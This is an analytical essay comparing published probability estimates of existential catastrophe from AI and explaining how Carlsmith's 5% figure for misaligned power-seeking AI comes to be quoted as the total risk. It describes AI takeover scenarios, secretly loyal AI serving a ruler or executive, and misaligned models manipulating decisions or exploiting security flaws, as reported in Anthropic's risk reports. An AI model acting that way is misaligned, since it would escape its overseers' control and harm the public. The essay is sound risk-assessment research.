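Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), begin with the ways humanity could survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might give it no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that wants to. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so the probability is

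P(destruction) = P(no technical barrier) × P(no ban) × P(unsafe goals) × P(oversight fails),

where each probability assumes that the earlier protections have failed. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, the result is 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that a lower estimate requires great confidence. For example, someone who gives barriers and bans a combined 80% chance of working still has to give goals and oversight a combined 75% chance to get the risk down to 5%.

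The paper's other examples range from a risk of 0.01%, if each protection has a 90% chance of working, to 66%, if each has a 10% chance. For someone who gives each protection a 5% to 25% chance, the paper gives a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 32%.

In this argument, one success is enough for survival, so adding another way to survive lowers the estimated risk, just as adding another premise does in Carlsmith's argument. This differs from the reversal Lifland wanted, in which everything on the list has to go right. Starting from survival still shifts the burden of proof, because optimists have to explain which protection they expect to work.

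The paper counts extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy to AI systems so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't count AI merely holding political control. People under a human ruler have lost their autonomy to a person rather than to AI, so humanity has survived by these definitions. In one of the paper's survival stories, powerful people ban further AI development to entrench their own authority.

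Cappelen and colleagues' estimate would probably include the case if the ruler used AI to kill everyone. They name terrorist misuse and rogue AI as two of the most salient routes to destruction, and their technical barrier has to be strong enough to prevent both. They allow that some misuse could instead count as a different cause of destruction, especially if the AI added only a little to what a terrorist group could already do. Their estimate covers a few thousand years, compared with about fifty for Carlsmith's.

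### Company risk reports

AI companies now publish claims about the risk from misalignment alone in models they have already built. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Until then, misuse by people had been the main reason the company's safety policy came into force.

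In a second report, in February 2026, Anthropic kept the rating at very low but not negligible. The report describes models that use their access inside a powerful organisation to manipulate decisions or exploit security flaws, whether because they pursue dangerous goals or because they make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. Carlsmith would exclude the mistakes as failures of competence, so Anthropic's category is wider than his in this respect.

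The sabotage assessment still doesn't cover a ruler's intended power-seeking. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the assessment was largely about what models do without malicious human input. Anthropic had also found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapons in tests. Someone who reads only the sabotage rating could easily miss this evidence about misuse.

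Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the new report covers the period up to 15 July and considers a non-exhaustive list of three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Human takeover is not among them, although automated research could make it easier.

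The weapons section shows that the misalignment rating gives little information about misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this eleven-month lapse the most serious thing in the document. A model that helped a contractor make a weapon might be doing exactly what the contractor asked, so the lapse could increase the danger from people without changing the misalignment rating.

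Part of the misalignment section may still apply to human plots to seize power. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. An employee who secretly trained a model to serve a would-be dictator would seem to be engineering misalignment. But if a company's leaders ordered a coup using a model that openly obeyed them, the model would not be misaligned with the company.

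The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the low rating was probably right, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They relied solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

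If current models can't overpower a government, they are also less useful to a person plotting to seize power. That offers some reassurance about human takeover, but the reassurance won't last if models keep improving.

### Similar figures for different events

The last column of the table shows whether each estimate counts a case in which a ruler uses loyal AI to dominate the world permanently but leaves most people alive.

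| Estimate | Event | Figure | Period | Does the ruler count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking | 5%, then over 10% | By 2070 | No |
| Reviewers of Carlsmith's report | The same | 0.00002% to over 77% | By 2070 | No |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 10% | Next 100 years | Probably not |
| FHI, 2008 | Extinction from superintelligent AI | 5% | By 2100 | No |
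| Bensinger, 2021 | Much less valuable future, for lack of technical safety research | 20% | No limit | Unclear |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Much less valuable future, because AI doesn't do what its deployers want | 30% | No limit | No |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines outperform people at everything | 5% | No limit | Yes |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment of the species from AI advances | 5% | No limit | Unclear |
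| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | No limit | Probably not |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | By 2100 | No |
| Cappelen and colleagues, 2025 | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy to AI | At least 5% | A few thousand years | No |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment of its own models | "Low" | Models up to July 2026 | No |

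Many of these figures are near 5% or 10%, but they are estimates of different risks, so their similarity doesn't mean the forecasters agree. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% in answer to Carlsmith's question, which excludes rulers like this one, and another gives 5% for an extremely bad outcome from AI, which includes them. If the first also expects a 5% risk from such rulers, and the two risks don't overlap, her total is at least 10%, while the second forecaster's is still 5%.

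## How forecasters divide the risk between misaligned AI and everything else

A few people have estimated the risk on both sides of Carlsmith's boundary, giving one probability for misaligned AI and another for the other ways AI could ruin the future. Their totals range from barely larger than the risk from misaligned AI to about four times as large.

### A survey about causes

In an August 2020 survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. A sixth option covered anything else. Seventy-five researchers replied.

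| Scenario | What happens | Would Carlsmith count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes, unless its designers wanted this |
| Influence-seeking | Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all control of the future | Yes |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence | Only if the AIs seek power and nearly everyone is disempowered |
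| War | People fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | No |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside a war of that kind | No |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". These medians add up to no more than 82.5%, but medians don't have to add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do. For example, if three researchers each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%.

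For the same reason, the share of the risk that comes from misaligned AI has to be calculated from each researcher's own total for the first three scenarios, not by adding the three medians. The median of those totals was 50%, while the separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. So for the median respondent, the total risk was twice the risk from these three scenarios. The ratio of total risk to risk from misaligned AI could be a bit lower, because some of the "other" scenarios may also have involved misaligned AI. Most of the "other" scenarios that respondents described had no public write-up.

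The respondents had little confidence in their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about fair dice). They also disagreed. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, but almost two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

The other half of the risk is also much broader than intended power-seeking, since it includes war and terrorism. A human takeover would presumably count as misuse, but the published results don't show how much of the misuse figure comes from takeovers.

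The same researchers also estimated how likely such a catastrophe was. Their median estimate was about 10% overall and about 5% within the next 50 years, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. That 50-year period ends in 2070, the date Carlsmith used, so the median researcher gave all kinds of AI catastrophe combined the same 5% that Carlsmith gave one kind. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would put the risk from misaligned AI by 2070 at roughly 2.5%, if the even split also held for that period. But individual estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so the difference between 2.5% and 5% means little.

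### Christiano's 46%

Paul Christiano published a more detailed breakdown in 2023, after people misinterpreted some numbers he had given on a podcast. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
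| Most people die in some other way, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The first two rows add up to 22% for AI takeover, and the total is 2.1 times that. If only the first row counted as misaligned AI, the total would be 3.1 times the risk from misaligned AI. It isn't obvious how Carlsmith's definition would apply to the second row, because that definition depends on what a system's designers intended, and the designers in this row are themselves AI.

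Christiano's last two rows, 24% in all, cover a mixture of risks. His examples for the last row are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. A human takeover could easily lead to a permanent dystopia, but the other two don't require anyone to seek power. He also wouldn't describe all the deaths in the third row as "from AI". Some would happen because AI had sped up technological change so much that something else killed people soon afterwards. These deaths still belong in total AI risk if they wouldn't have happened without AI.

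He warned readers not to rely on these numbers. Only the first 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. He asked people to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

A commenter on the post made the same estimates and put AI takeover at 24%, close to Christiano's figure, but other catastrophes at only about 7%, which makes the total just 1.3 times the risk of AI takeover. The commenter thought the world was very robust and would take active effort to derail. Christiano agreed about extinction but not about takeover or other lasting failures, because he saw no outside feedback that would correct society's course after one of them. The risk to assign to human takeover depends heavily on this disagreement. If bad regimes tend to collapse or reform, Christiano's 15% for other failures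 should probably be cut by more than half, but if nothing pushes them to, his number is reasonable.

The commenter also assigned 33% to futures that fit none of the categories. If half of those went badly without an AI takeover, the total risk of a bad future would be about twice the risk of AI takeover, much as it is in Christiano's estimates.

### What Christiano said in 2026

Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. In *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He expected that AI might soon automate AI research and make progress much faster, while companies were still training their systems to maximize reward.

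In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He meant a situation such as AI overpowering governments and making the decisions people used to make. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives his probability of a takeover as "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

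Christiano's later estimate of even odds is close to the one he gave in the comments on his 2023 post, where he put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent one. His view of how soon a takeover could happen has changed more.

None of these 2026 statements includes a probability for human takeover, war or any other risk besides misaligned AI, so they don't give a new ratio. The new 15% shouldn't be combined with the 46% from 2023. It matches his earlier figure for takeover by AI that humans build, but it covers only three years, while the earlier figure had no calendar deadline.

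### A low estimate for misaligned AI

The largest ratio comes from an optimist about alignment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. One reviewer who disagreed put the probability that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at only 2.6%, by multiplying five numbers:

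- 90% that people build superintelligent agents;
- 30% that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned;
- 30% that better alignment methods fail too;
- 40% that no alarming near miss persuades people to shut the AI down;
- 80% that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

The reviewer gave a higher probability, "maybe about 8%", to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If this doesn't overlap with the 2.6% risk from misaligned AI, the total is 10.6%, about four times the misalignment figure. The review doesn't break the 8% into steps, so it is much harder to examine than the 2.6%.

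Most of the gap comes from the reviewer's confidence in alignment. If the chance that ordinary training fails were 60% instead of 30%, and everything else stayed the same, the risk from misaligned AI would double to 5.2%. The risks from dictators and terrorists would not change, so the total would be 13.2%, and the ratio of total risk to misaligned AI risk would fall from 4.1 to 2.5.

### An estimate that puts the line somewhere else

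In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems that could eliminate humanity without humans being able to stop them will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. If wanting to eliminate humanity is treated as equivalent to doing it, the 30% applies to the remaining 80%, adding 24 points for a total of 44%.

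Alexander nevertheless gives 20% as his "p(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. That figure matches only the first number, so a reader who took it as the total would miss more than half of the risk he describes.

It is hard to say how much of the other 24 points comes from misaligned AI, because Alexander includes AI that is only partly misaligned, AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, and a nuclear war or lethal bioweapon on the way to superintelligence. The ratio of the total 44% risk to the risk from misalignment would be 1 if partly misaligned AI accounted for all 24 points, and 2.2 if it accounted for none.

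Alexander explains why he isn't more worried about coups. A chief executive who wanted to make an AI secretly loyal would need help from alignment researchers, and from security staff who ought to notice unauthorised changes. Alexander compares this to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors, which is possible but hardly ever happens. He finds a government coup scarier, though he thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and prevent one. The comparison works best while companies still need people for this work, and Davidson worries about what happens once AI can do it instead.

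Alexander also thinks most successful coups would probably turn out fine. In a world with plenty for everyone, a dictator whose position was completely secure would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. His estimate therefore includes only the worst human takeovers.

### Experts on smaller and nearer catastrophes

A much larger group has compared misalignment with concentrated power, though not for existential catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses,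 or a comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as authoritarian lock-in.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |

These experts seem to think misaligned AI and concentrated power are about equally likely to cause a catastrophe of this size by 2030. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation under current practices runs from about 12% to 25%, so the one-point difference in the first column is too small to be meaningful. The experts expected safeguards to help somewhat less with concentrated power than with misaligned AI. One expert said this was because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to benefit from concentrated power, which technical measures alone can't easily change.

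Adding these percentages or taking a ratio of them would be wrong, because the categories overlap and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen. Their definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could do great harm without anyone seizing power. Their threshold for a catastrophe is also far lower than Carlsmith's. A $100 billion loss is a tenth of the damage his fourth premise requires, and his argument needs two more premises to reach an existential catastrophe.

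A February 2026 survey measured priorities rather than likelihood. Its 59 respondents were attending a small meeting for leaders and researchers working on existential risk. Forty-three wanted their field to put more resources into preventing AI-enabled human takeover, while respondents on average leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. They could still have thought human takeover was the less likely of the two risks but badly neglected, since most of the field already works on misalignment.

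Respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but the question covered every cause and didn't ask for a breakdown. One critic complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people and prominently featured memos promoting work on human takeover. An organiser accepted that this could have had some effect, but thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

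### Why none of the ratios fits Carlsmith's 5%

Five of these sources allow a calculation.

| Source | AI takeover or misaligned AI | Everything else | Total | Total divided by the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2020 (shares of the risk) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 24% | 46% | 2.1 |
| Commenter on Christiano's post | 24% | 7% | 31% | 1.3 |
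| Reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2.6% | About 8% | 10.6% | 4.1 |
| Alexander | 20% to 44% | 0% to 24% | 44% | 1.0 to 2.2 |

Multiplying Carlsmith's 5.1% by these ratios would give a total between 5% and 21%. That range isn't an estimate of total AI risk, because each ratio depends on the forecaster's view of misalignment as well as their view of everything else. The reviewer has the highest ratio, but only because they put the risk from misalignment at just 2.6%. They give other routes to catastrophe 8%, much less than Christiano's 24%.

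Someone could instead add other people's figures for "everything else" to Carlsmith's number. Using the commenter's 7% would give about 12%, and Christiano's 24% would give about 29%. Neither method is right, because multiplying treats the other risks as proportional to misalignment risk and adding treats them as independent of it. Easier alignment could make a loyal army easier to build, in which case the risk from such an army would rise as misalignment risk fell, and both assumptions would be wrong.

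The estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's runs to 2070 and allows a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by then. Christiano's total covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, whenever that is, while Alexander starts from the point when people can no longer stop AI. The reviewer limits the 8% to the near future but gives no date for the 2.6%.

The ratio of total risk to takeover risk also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If Christiano's estimate included only outcomes in which most people die within ten years, it would be 11% for AI takeover and 9% for everything else, and the ratio would fall from 2.1 to 1.8. The difference is larger for extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance that an AI takeover leads to human extinction at around 25%. On that estimate, a 20% risk of AI takeover implies a 5% risk of extinction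 from takeover, so one person's takeover figure is not comparable with another's extinction figure.

Even "AI takeover" has more than one meaning. Redwood Research counts only takeovers by AI systems that seriously violate their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. This would exclude robots secretly loyal to a chief executive and AI whose developer wanted it to replace humanity. Christiano defines takeover as a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people. That seems to cover AI meant to replace humanity, so his 22% estimate may include a little intended power-seeking.

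No published estimate appears to isolate existential catastrophes caused by intended power-seeking. Davidson's 10% for an AI-enabled coup, which covers the next 30 years according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, comes closer than most, but it isn't an estimate of existential risk. Estimates that separate misaligned AI from other risks provide only rough upper limits. Apart from AI built to replace humanity, intended power-seeking can account for at most 24 percentage points of Christiano's total and about 8 of the reviewer's. Neither source gives a lower limit, so either forecaster's figure could be close to zero.

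## How the figure comes to be quoted as the total risk from AI

Carlsmith states the limits of his estimate, but mostly outside the sentences people are likely to quote. In the introduction to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he writes that he focuses on "a very specific type of worry" and that there are many other worries about AI, including other ways it could cause an existential catastrophe.

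The abstract and introduction both state the estimate in sentences that rely on the surrounding text. The abstract gives about 5% for "an existential catastrophe of this kind", and the kind is defined a few lines earlier. The introduction gives the same figure for "scenarios in which (1)–(6) are true", which can't be understood without the list of premises. Carlsmith uses a self-contained description only near the end, where he multiplies the probabilities of the premises and refers to existential catastrophe "from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070". Anyone quoting the earlier passages has to describe the event themselves, and the shortest description is "AI risk".

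The title does little to show that the estimate covers only misaligned AI, because it refers to power-seeking AI without the word "misaligned", and robots that seize power on a ruler's orders are also seeking power. Carlsmith used the same shorthand in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he used p to stand for an existential catastrophe "from power-seeking AI before 2070". He clearly still meant misaligned AI, since he included the word "misaligned" later in the same reply.

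### How other people have described it

Nate Soares shortened the description in 2021 in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, as did a student in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *power seeking ai and existential risk*. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) cite the later figure of over 10% in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* lists both figures in a table of expert estimates.

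| Source | Description of the event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, near the end of his report | Existential catastrophe "from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070" | Nothing |
| Forum summary | AI "causing an existential catastrophe by 2070" | "Misaligned" and "power-seeking" are missing |
| Soares | "Catastrophic risk from AI by 2070" | "Existential" is missing too |
| Bales and colleagues | "An AI catastrophe" by 2070 | The same |
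| EA Crux Project | "Extinction Probability" | The cause and date are missing, and extinction replaces existential catastrophe |

Soares knew what Carlsmith had estimated, because he went on to dispute the argument in detail. He was commenting on Carlsmith's own report, so he had little need to say which event the 5% referred to. But his comments were later published as a post, and someone who reads only its opening will see him agree that there is at least a 5% chance of catastrophic risk from AI. Soares also added the words "at least" himself, whereas Carlsmith's 5% was a central estimate that could have been too high or too low.

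The forum summary describes the risk inconsistently. It opens with the broad description, then gives its author's own values for the six premises, which multiply to about 14%, and correctly calls the result the probability of existential catastrophe "from misaligned, power-seeking AI". The title of the next chart omits those words again and refers to the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. The chart plots 100,000 products of six random numbers between 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is between 1% and 2%, as it would be for any six-step argument, so the chart is not evidence about AI, although a reader who took the title literally would think it was.

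Bales and colleagues have a better excuse, because they explain early on that they are leaving out human error and malicious misuse, and add that those risks may be just as large. Their sentence about Carlsmith follows a remark about "the sources we discuss", so a careful reader will understand that its scope is limited. But someone who copies the sentence into another paper will probably not copy the explanation from the previous page. The sentence is the same in the January 2024 preprint and in the manuscript they posted as forthcoming in *Philosophy Compass*.

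Even the limited scope that Bales and colleagues describe differs slightly from Carlsmith's. His estimate excludes cases where people deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals. Bales and colleagues mention in a footnote that people might do this, in which case the danger wouldn't depend on AI systems adopting such goals as a means to something else.

The wiki's table has the most problems. Its "Extinction Probability" column includes Ord's 10%, which is for existential catastrophe, and a survey result that the table describes as covering "severe disempowerment". The table also seems to list the same survey of AI researchers twice, once under the year it was conducted and once under the year its results were published, which would explain why two rows give 5%. A second page on the site, EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, is more accurate, since it refers to catastrophe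 "through power-seeking behavior", but it introduces the report as a framework for estimating "AI existential risk".

These few papers, posts and wiki pages show how the qualifiers get lost, but not how often.

### Descriptions that keep the limits

Many people have described the estimate accurately. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told the outside experts reviewing the report that it was about whether "misaligned, power-seeking AI systems" would cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah gave his own figure as the chance of catastrophe "through the argument in this post", though readers need the post to know which risks that covers.

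Bensinger's 2021 survey post, *existential risk from ai survey results*, drew a comment from someone who kept a database of such estimates. The commenter found the survey's figures notably higher than Carlsmith's, but added that Carlsmith's estimate covered only one type of scenario and only the years before 2070. The commenter acknowledged that most of the estimates weren't directly comparable, but still compared them and advised readers to take the results with "oodles of salt".

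Hadshar's full title, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, states the limit on its scope, but "via Misaligned Power-Seeking" is the first part people drop when they shorten it. In an appendix, she matches each of Carlsmith's premises to one of her own claims and warns that the two lists are not identical. Carlsmith's third premise compares a system's behaviour with what its designers intended, while Hadshar's matching claim is that some systems will have goals "misaligned with human goals". An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant would not count as misaligned under Carlsmith's premise, but it could easily count as misaligned under Hadshar's claim, since most humans don't share the tyrant's goals.

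### What the mistakes do to the numbers

Suppose intended power-seeking adds 3.1 percentage points to Carlsmith's 5.1%, as in the earlier illustration where it causes catastrophe in a tenth of the worlds in which alignment is fairly easy. The total before rounding the two figures is 8.3%, so anyone who drops the qualifier and quotes 5% as the total risk from AI leaves out more than a third of it.

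Dropping "existential" widens the event, which also makes the quoted number too low. Carlsmith's 2021 values give a 13.5% chance that misaligned power-seeking does more than $1 trillion of damage. If that counts as a catastrophe, 5% is much too low even for the risk from misaligned AI alone. Replacing "existential catastrophe" with "extinction" makes the number too high. Redwood Research thinks only about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to human extinction. Applying that fraction to Carlsmith's 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment gives an extinction risk of about 1.4%. The wiki's 5% therefore has errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

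In one forum exchange, a commenter pointed out that high existential risk as a result of AI isn't the same claim as high existential risk from AI takeover. Another replied that this was splitting hairs, because most of the risks they were discussing were takeover risks. That is reasonable for someone who thinks takeover is nearly all of the danger. But for the reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* who gave misaligned AI 2.6% and other routes about 8%, quoting only the first figure would leave out about three-quarters of the risk.

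**Reading 5% risk as 95% safety.** The 5% estimate excludes intended power-seeking, so it doesn't imply a 95% chance that AI is safe. With the same 3.1 points added, the chance that neither misaligned AI nor intended power-seeking ruins the future by 2070 is about 92%. That sounds close to 95%, but the risk is about 60% higher. The mistake is easier to see with a narrower event, since a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that begins in Ohio wouldn't mean AI is 99.9% safe.

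When Bensinger objected to Carlsmith's estimate, he described it as 95% confidence that there wouldn't be "such a disaster", meaning one caused by misaligned, power-seeking AI. But in a later comment in the same discussion he wrote of "a 5% probability of disaster", and a reader who started with that comment could easily take him to mean any disaster involving AI.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's 10% as the probability that artificial superintelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. One reason it gives is that Ord also estimated other risks, so "we can compare the size of each risk". But Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI, and his estimates for other risks include some of the danger from superintelligence, so the comparison ranks AI by only part of its risk.

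In Ord's table, the risk from unaligned AI is 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics is 3.3%, a ratio of three to one. If half of the pandemic risk came from people who could only make the pathogen with an AI's help, and that half were counted as AI risk, the figures would be 11.7% and 1.7%, a ratio of seven to one. AI ranks first either way, but the order can change when the figures are closer. For example, Carlsmith's 5.1% would rank AI below a 6% risk from some other source, but adding the illustrative 3.1 points would bring AI to 8.2% and put it first.

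Even a correct total wouldn't be enough to decide how to spend money. A donor who gave to alignment research because AI had the larger total risk would be paying for work that addresses only part of that risk.

One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* compared figures for different events. The commenter concluded that Carlsmith, 80,000 Hours, a 2008 survey and Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, were "all at about a 3% estimate of AI risk", while AI safety researchers were at about 30%. The commenter explained the gap by saying that the first group gives low numbers to protect its reputation, and that the researchers chose the field because they were worried.

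The figures measure different things. Carlsmith's is for misaligned AI by 2070, and the 2008 survey's is for extinction by 2100. The safety researchers were asked about a much less valuable future, with no time limit. The Karnofsky figure quoted in the discussion was a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, not a risk estimate.

The missing time limit alone could explain some of the gap. If APS systems are certain to arrive eventually, and Carlsmith's other values still hold then, his 5.1% estimate becomes 7.9%. It makes sense to check how much of a disagreement comes from differences between the questions before attributing the rest to people's characters.

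Reading a total as the risk from misalignment is the reverse mistake, and it makes alignment research look more powerful than it is. Christiano's 46% covers every way humanity might irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and AI takeover accounts for 22 points of that. Someone who attributed all 46% to misalignment would expect a perfect solution to alignment to eliminate it. By Christiano's numbers, preventing every takeover would leave at least the other 24 points, and more if humanity ruined its future in another way in some of the cases where takeover was prevented.

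### The request for an overall figure

On 2 June 2021, five weeks after Carlsmith released his draft, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked him in the forum discussion for two estimates: all existential risk related to AI, and existential risk from every source. If the AI figure was much higher than 5%, Dai also wanted to know what the other main sources of risk were. Dai thought anyone discussing one type of existential risk should also give these broader estimates, and he gave three reasons.

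Categories of AI risk help people decide which risks to work on, but the size of a category depends on how someone defines it. A narrow definition of "existential risk from misaligned AI" can move some dangers into the broader category of AI-related risk, which lowers the estimate and may give readers "a false sense of security". Suppose a forecaster gives 6% to AI that takes over for its own purposes and 2% to AI with a secret loyalty to its maker. The risk from misaligned AI is 8% if the secretly loyal AI counts as misaligned and 6% if it doesn't, though the total risk is the same either way. Something like this happened in Bensinger's survey, where one respondent's answer depended heavily on how literally they read the question.

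Dai's third reason was that some people are more optimistic than others, which makes their absolute estimates hard to compare. If an optimist gives 2% to misaligned AI and 2% to everything else, and a pessimist gives 20% to each, their misalignment estimates differ by a factor of ten, but they agree that misaligned AI is half of the problem. That share matters most for dividing up a budget, and nobody could work it out from the misalignment estimates alone.

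Carlsmith did not answer this request in the discussion. The closest he came was a reply a month earlier to Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk. Belfield had noticed that ten of the eleven ways Carlsmith listed for an AI to gain power would also work for a small group of people in control of advanced AI. He asked whether the argument would read differently if someone replaced every misaligned system in it with a power-hungry group.

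Carlsmith answered that he was "definitely concerned about misuse scenarios too" and that the line between misuse and misalignment can be blurry. He had wanted to focus on misalignment in that document, and would mostly leave the big question of how to weigh the two "for another time". So he didn't think the excluded risk was negligible, but he gave no number for it or indication of its rough size.

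The figure is quoted as the total partly because the wider total has no settled name. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post asked him for a short phrase to describe the 46%. The commenter had been using "AI-related x-risk", "AI x-risk" and "AI risk" (x-risk is short for existential risk), but suspected that Christiano would object because he didn't regard most of the 46% as coming "from AI". "AI-related x-risk" seems the best of the three, because it doesn't imply that an AI was to blame. "AI risk" is the worst, because people use it for both the total and the part caused by misalignment.

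The same commenter, who put the total risk at 80–90%, had misread Christiano's estimate of it as closer to 20% than to 50%. They may have been thinking of his 22% figure for AI takeover. Once both were talking about the same event, the gap between their estimates shrank to about 40 points, though neither had changed their mind.

### The case for a narrow estimate

Most of this isn't Carlsmith's fault. He stated the scope in the abstract, the introduction and the premises, and he couldn't stop other people from dropping it when they quoted him. He also had good reasons for choosing a narrow question.

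People can argue about a narrow claim in detail. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, doubted that Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities would produce any great insight. Carlsmith replied that he had a humbler aim: to set out an argument that many people already took seriously, with rough values that readers could accept or reject one at a time. The reviewers' totals differed enormously, but the reviewers were all answering the same question, so they could at least see which premises they disagreed about. If each of them had also included coups, wars and engineered viruses, the totals would have been even harder to interpret.

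The narrow figure is also the right one for judging work on alignment. Carlsmith told Belfield that misalignment and misuse differ in a big practical way, because some kinds of technical work are more relevant to misalignment. If a research programme would prevent a tenth of the catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, it would reduce the risk by about 0.5 percentage points on Carlsmith's 2021 numbers. Applying the tenth to the illustrative total of 8.3% would overstate the reduction as 0.8 points, because that total includes coups, which the programme would not prevent.

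There is a decent argument for Carlsmith giving no figure for the risks his estimate excluded. He had thought hard about misalignment but much less about how to weigh it against misuse, and people might have quoted an offhand guess about dictators as widely as the number he had worked on. Christiano's experience supports this a bit, since he warned that only one of his percentages had much to do with his job, and people still quote another of them, 46%.

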